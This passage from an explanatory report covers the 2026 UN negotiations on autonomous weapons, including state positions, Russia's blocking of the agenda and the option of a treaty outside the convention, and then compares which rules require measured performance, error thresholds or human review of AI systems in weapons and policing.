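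The group also agreed that people must exercise control and judgement and be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. Another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records In den Bosch calling the result "monumental". Austria's delegate, however, complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute.

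Most of those changes reportedly came from the United States and Russia. IANS, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets identified by AI. The final text also no longer mentions explainability and traceability, which would have helped investigators find out why a weapon selected its target. The United States had already rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

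Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations. It said each state should conduct weapons reviews according to its existing duties, which for Turkey don't include those under Article 36.

In October the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But a large majority can't overrule a member of the convention. When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to the terms on which observers could take part.

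The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord. It made no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

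The main states remain far apart:

| State or group | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to exercise human control |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | Prefer a non-binding agreement |
| China | Reportedly open to a binding protocol, but abstained in the General Assembly vote |
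| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed starting treaty negotiations |

IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* is the source for the American and Israeli positions. It also lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, instead groups France and Germany with Britain as favouring non-binding rules. France and Germany may want binding rules eventually but may have been willing to accept less in November.

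Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto those negotiations. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, including 66 members of the convention, just over half of the total, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries building the most advanced weapons could stay out.

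### Which rules require measured performance

Some of these rules oblige somebody to measure how well a system works. Others can be satisfied by completing a procedure.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Must anyone measure performance before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined Additional Protocol I | Not expressly, because the duty is to make a legal determination |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | US military, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, in realistic tests |
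| White House memorandum of April 2025 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Yes, for high-impact AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and police in the EU, from December 2027 | Yes for developers, but police duties are mainly procedural |
| UN elements of September 2026 | Nobody yet, since they aren't binding | No explicit requirement to show reliability |

The British equality duty is harder to classify. After *Bridges*, it requires police to take reasonable steps to find out whether their software is biased, which in practice means someone has to test it.

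None of the rules in the table sets a maximum error rate. A single limit would make little sense, because a rate that is tolerable for choosing where to send a patrol car is far too high for choosing whom to bomb. But if the law sets no limit, the developer or the buyer has to choose one, and both have a reason to choose one that the system can meet. The EU's requirement to set thresholds before testing at least stops developers from choosing them after seeing the results.

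Human oversight is mostly procedural under all of these rules. A police force could prove that a trained officer had reviewed every flag and still not know how many incorrect flags the officer had accepted.
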